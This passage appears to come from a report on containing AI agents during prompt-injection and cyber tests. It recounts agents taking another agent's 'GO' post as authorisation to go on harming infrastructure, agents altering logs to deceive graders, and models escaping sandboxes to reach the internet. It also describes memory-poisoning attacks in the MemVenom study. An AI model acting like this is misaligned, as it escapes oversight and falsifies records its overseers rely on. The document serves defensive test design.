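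One of the agents wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. No outside attacker wrote that message, but someone who can plant text might exploit the same trust through indirect prompt injection. An agent that would otherwise stay inside the sandbox might therefore leave it after reading injected text.

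Some agents also tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automatic grader. OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs its graders and monitors used. Tests with falsified observations also need logs that are protected from the agent, since a successful injection could make the agent hide what it did.

### What testers do now

After its own incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests while they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. By 1 October, it had resumed most of its evaluations.

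Anthropic made similar changes in August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. If a model tries to escape or obtains internet access, a program blocks it immediately and alerts staff. Anthropic also asks outside testers to run its models without internet access and to check whether each task is possible. Before the main test, the testers must have the model search the sandbox for flaws while people supervise it closely.

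OpenAI went further and removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" of saved web pages that agents can still search and browse. In September, a configuration mistake let a model get out of this environment too. OpenAI paused training again and set teams of AI agents to look for other weaknesses.

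Those agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing, but they did find previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Testers therefore have to defend the connections they use for monitoring as carefully as the ones the agent uses. A stronger model may also find escape routes that these agents missed, just as it may find injections that a weaker model missed.

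OpenAI now requires its boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It also recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on each other. A second barrier helps much less if one mistake can disable both. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, an attempt gets past both once in 10,000. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as an administrator account that controls both, an attempt gets past both about once in 900.

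Testers could instead remove every physical connection to the internet, which engineers call air-gapping. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that this would require research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. His objection is weaker for a small injection test, which may need only one disconnected computer if the agent's model can run on it. A model that runs only on its developer's servers needs at least one connection.

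### Stops for real machines

A 30-minute deadline for responding to an alert is far too slow for a robot. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a false reading can make a real arm move within a fraction of a second, so the robot needs an automatic stop that does not depend on the sensor or software under attack.

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller closes the gripper until the force sensor reads 20 newtons, and an attacker makes the sensor report half the true force. The gripper will squeeze with 40 newtons. A software limit of 30 newtons will not help if it uses the same sensor, like a safety monitor that shares the robot's camera. Engineers could instead limit the current to the gripper. If each amp produces 25 newtons of grip, a power supply that cannot deliver more than 1.2 amps limits the steady force to 30 newtons, whatever the sensor reports.

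The arm can still hit hard because it is moving. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed. At 1 metre per second, an arm with an effective mass of 20 kilograms carries 10 joules. At a quarter of that speed, it carries about 0.6 joules. Engineers can set the speed limit in the motor drive, provided the agent's software cannot change it.

If the emergency stop is a message on the robot's network, an attacker or a misled agent may be able to block it. A safer design is a circuit that powers the motors only while it is closed, so that pressing the button or cutting the wire stops the robot. Losing power can make the arm fall or the gripper drop its load, so the arm needs brakes that engage when the power fails, and the area below the load must be empty.

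Each kind of harm may need its own shutoff device. The water plant's float switch can prevent an overflow, but the pump motor needs a heat-sensitive cutout to protect it from constant restarts. Engineers should test these devices before the attacks begin, while the agent's software is commanding the machine to keep running. If a device works in all 300 tests under the conditions they plan to use, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below about 1%.

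Speed limits and emergency stops restrict what the test can measure. At a quarter of its normal speed, the robot has more time to correct a mistake, so the test may understate the effect of a false image. An emergency stop ends the run before the testers know how hard the collision would have been. They can continue the run in simulation from the last recorded position, but the result depends on the simulated contact forces. They should count each emergency stop as a failure of the agent's software, especially if the deployed robot will not have the same stop.

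Singh and colleagues' guarded cell keeps people out, so contact with people is one of the risks left untested. Engineers could use an instrumented dummy to measure the force of contact without risking an injury, but a dummy doesn't step aside or reach for the box as a person might.

### Live browsing with dummy targets

Browser tests can also keep some parts real and replace the dangerous ones. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave three web agents ordinary tasks on public websites, such as finding a job or checking a flight. It paired each task with a harmful goal that the agent could pursue on a local server. The content meant to mislead the agent was in its memory, so the researchers did not have to post it on a public site.

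| Harmful goal | Local substitute | What counts as success for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a fraudulent page | A decoy page that collects no real passwords | The browser reaches the page |
| Reveal private data | A profile with invented details and a marked string of text | The server receives the marked string |
| Transfer money | A bank with demonstration credits | The server records the expected recipient and amount |
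| Delete a file | A file manager with placeholder files | The server marks the chosen file as deleted |

The agent still has to handle the layout and clutter of real websites, but the intended victims are all fake. The local server records exactly what happened, so the researchers do not need a language model to judge whether the attack worked. They judged the user's original task separately and did not count a visit to a dummy page as progress on it.

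The sandbox contains the harm only if the agent pursues the harmful goals as written. A confused agent could submit a form on the live site, and the local server would not stop it. One of the agents was told not to create accounts, log in or make final submissions. Those instructions reduce the risk, but they are not enough to contain the agent because the test is designed to make it disregard its instructions.

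Testers could add a stronger boundary by giving the agent no real passwords or payment cards and placing a filter between the browser and the internet. The filter would let the agent load approved pages but block uploads and form submissions. It would also have to check the web addresses the agent requests, because an address can carry data to the site's owner. These restrictions would rule out some ordinary tasks, such as making a purchase.

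Live pages also make small effects harder to measure. In one comparison, an agent's success on ordinary tasks rose from 23.5% to 41.2% after the researchers added the attack to its memory. Those percentages match 4 and 7 successes out of 17, so chance or a change in the websites could easily explain the rise.

The dummy pages' addresses show that they are on the local computer, so an agent may treat them as a test or as safer than an outside site. Testers could instead give the pages ordinary-looking addresses that only the test browser can reach. Even then, testers would not learn whether an agent can be tricked into misusing a real shop's Buy button, because every harmful goal in the design sends the agent away from the live site.

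A saved copy of the web avoids contact with real sites, and testers can plant an instruction anywhere in it. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But to study an attack that misuses an online shop's Buy button, testers would have to build a substitute for the checkout or get the shop owner's permission to use a test account.
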